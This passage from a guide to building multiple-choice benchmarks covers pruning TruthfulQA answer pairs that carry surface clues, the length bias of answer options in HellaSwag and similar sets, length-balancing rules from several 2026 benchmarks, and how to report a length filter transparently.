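6. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above 0.53. Continue until no more can return.

Suppose true answers usually contain more negations and more words than false ones, and the program gives these features weights of 0.7 and 0.2. In one pair, the true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than the false one but is 0.5 standard deviations shorter. The pair's total is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Word count adds nothing because the longer answer in this pair is false, which helps to balance the set.

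The recalculation in step 4 matters because removing pairs changes which clues are left. When Namjoo and colleagues ranked the pairs once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. The full algorithm lowered it to 0.528 and kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. After this filtering, the six-feature program classified 52.2% of the answers correctly.

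That fall shows that the algorithm works as designed, but the test uses the same six features as the pruning, so other clues may remain, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. Better evidence comes from 131 new questions they wrote with the usual clues reversed, so that the false answers were long, hedged and negated. They trained nine classifiers to recognise true answers, once on the full TruthfulQA and once on the pruned set. Five did significantly better on the reversed questions after training on the pruned set. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the pruned one, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Pruning had therefore reduced its reliance on the clues but not eliminated it.

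Pruning mostly preserved the model rankings. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between scores on the pruned and full benchmarks was 0.915. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, but 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set, so the difference could be chance. A small change in the rankings might be an improvement if some models had been gaining more than others from the clues.

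Pruning by clues can leave some topics poorly covered. The pruning that Namjoo and colleagues describe as broad kept all 11 questions in a category where the answer depends on where the speaker is, but only 1 of 10 on politics, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 6 of 22 on superstitions. Superstitions are a large part of what a test of common misconceptions should cover, and the true answer to a question about one is often that nothing happens, so the negation is part of the correct answer. Pruning by clues can therefore cause construct underrepresentation, as trimming by length can, and weighting won't help much when only one of ten politics questions remains.

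### Balance the lengths of the answer options

A benchmark builder could limit every question to between 10 and 20 words without changing the answer options. Any clue in the length of the options would remain, so it needs a separate fix.

Option length can distort scores even when it doesn't help identify the answer, as in HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, chose correctly 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest of the four and 59% of the time when it wasn't. The right ending is the longest in 23% of the questions, about what chance would produce, so always choosing the longest would do no better than guessing.

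The scoring method partly explains the preference for long endings. Evaluators often average the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to each word-piece of an ending, and count the ending with the highest average as the model's choice. Later parts of a text are easier to predict because more text comes before them, so long endings tend to get higher averages. The preference also has other causes. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found a preference for long options in models of different sizes that answer questions about images. In one model, the preference appeared about halfway through the network's layers, before the model had settled on an answer.

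Two benchmarks from 2026 have explicit rules for balancing options. *EgoTools*, whose questions have eight options, compares the correct answer with the seven wrong ones:

*z* = (length of the correct answer − mean length of the wrong answers) / standard deviation of the wrong answers' lengths

Its builders repair any question in which *z* is above 1.5 or below −1.5. In an earlier version, *z* averaged 2.21, so the correct answer was usually much longer than the others. After the repairs, *z* averaged −0.15.

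*TRIP-Evaluate* normally limits the longest answer option to 1.25 times the length of the shortest. It raises the limit to 1.35 if the correct option isn't the longest and the shortest doesn't look like careless filler.

The rules reject different questions. If the correct option always has 50 characters and the wrong ones always have 45, the ratio is 1.11 and every question passes the *TRIP-Evaluate* rule, even though the correct option is always the longest. The *EgoTools* rule would reject all of them. If seven wrong options have 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 characters and the correct one has 78, *z* is 1.4 and the question passes the *EgoTools* rule, but its ratio is 4, so it fails the *TRIP-Evaluate* rule. The *TRIP-Evaluate* rule is also hard to apply to short factual options, since "Lyon" and "Marseille" have a ratio of 2.25.

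Chizhov and colleagues also recommend checking that, across the whole benchmark, the correct option is the longest, the second longest and so on about equally often. This would catch correct options that are always slightly longer than the others.

Lengthening only some of the wrong options weakens the length clue but doesn't remove it. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the correct option was the single longest in over 55% of the questions, against 25% expected by chance. The builders lengthened 136 wrong options, which reduced the figure to 43.2%. As they point out, choosing the longest option would now fail more often than it succeeds, but it would still score at least 18 percentage points more than guessing. They also argue that comparisons between models remain valid because the clue affects all models equally. They would have to test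 this, since some models may rely on length more than others.

Lengthening a wrong option can make it correct. *BenchMarker* reports that when language models were used to write extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, the share of questions in which a supposedly wrong option was actually right rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes and has both "zero" and "does not change" as options. Namjoo and colleagues had the same problem in their first batch of reversed questions, where adding a negation to a false answer sometimes made it true.

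Even a benchmark with carefully balanced lengths can be partly solvable without its main input. After all the repairs to *EgoTools*, a model that saw only the text of the questions still answered 42.7% correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 51.7% with frames from the video. Some of that accuracy may come from ordinary knowledge of how people use tools.

### If the builder still wants to trim

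A builder who decides on a length filter anyway can give readers what they need to judge it:

1. **State the reason.** "We removed questions under ten words because 14 of the 60 we read had lost their endings" is a reason that others can check. "To ensure quality" isn't.
2. **Publish the limits and the counts.** Say which text the limit applies to, the unit, the tokenizer if the unit is tokens, and how many questions the filter removed at each end. A breakdown by topic and source shows whether the filter removed more of some than of others.
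3. **Release the removed questions.** If the full pool is already public, a list of the kept questions is enough. Namjoo and colleagues published such a list, along with a script that rebuilds their 476 pairs from the original 790. If the builder is worried that models will train on the removed questions, an outside evaluator can hold them privately.
4. **Report scores with and without them.** Readers need the accuracy on the kept questions, the accuracy on the removed ones and the share removed, so that they can substitute the share in their own work. Questions with no valid answer should have a separate count and no score. If the removed questions are too expensive to run, a random sample of 50 will give a rough figure.
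5. **Narrow the claim.** The limit belongs next to the score, in the abstract and on the leaderboard as well as in an appendix.

For a benchmark of contract law, the resulting statement could be this short:

> We removed the 120 of 1,000 questions that had more than 2,000 words of context, because we want to measure knowledge of contract law, not the ability to read long documents. Model A scores 82% on the 880 questions we kept, 71% on the 120 we removed and 80.7% on all 1,000. Our headline score of 82% applies only to questions with up to 2,000 words of context.
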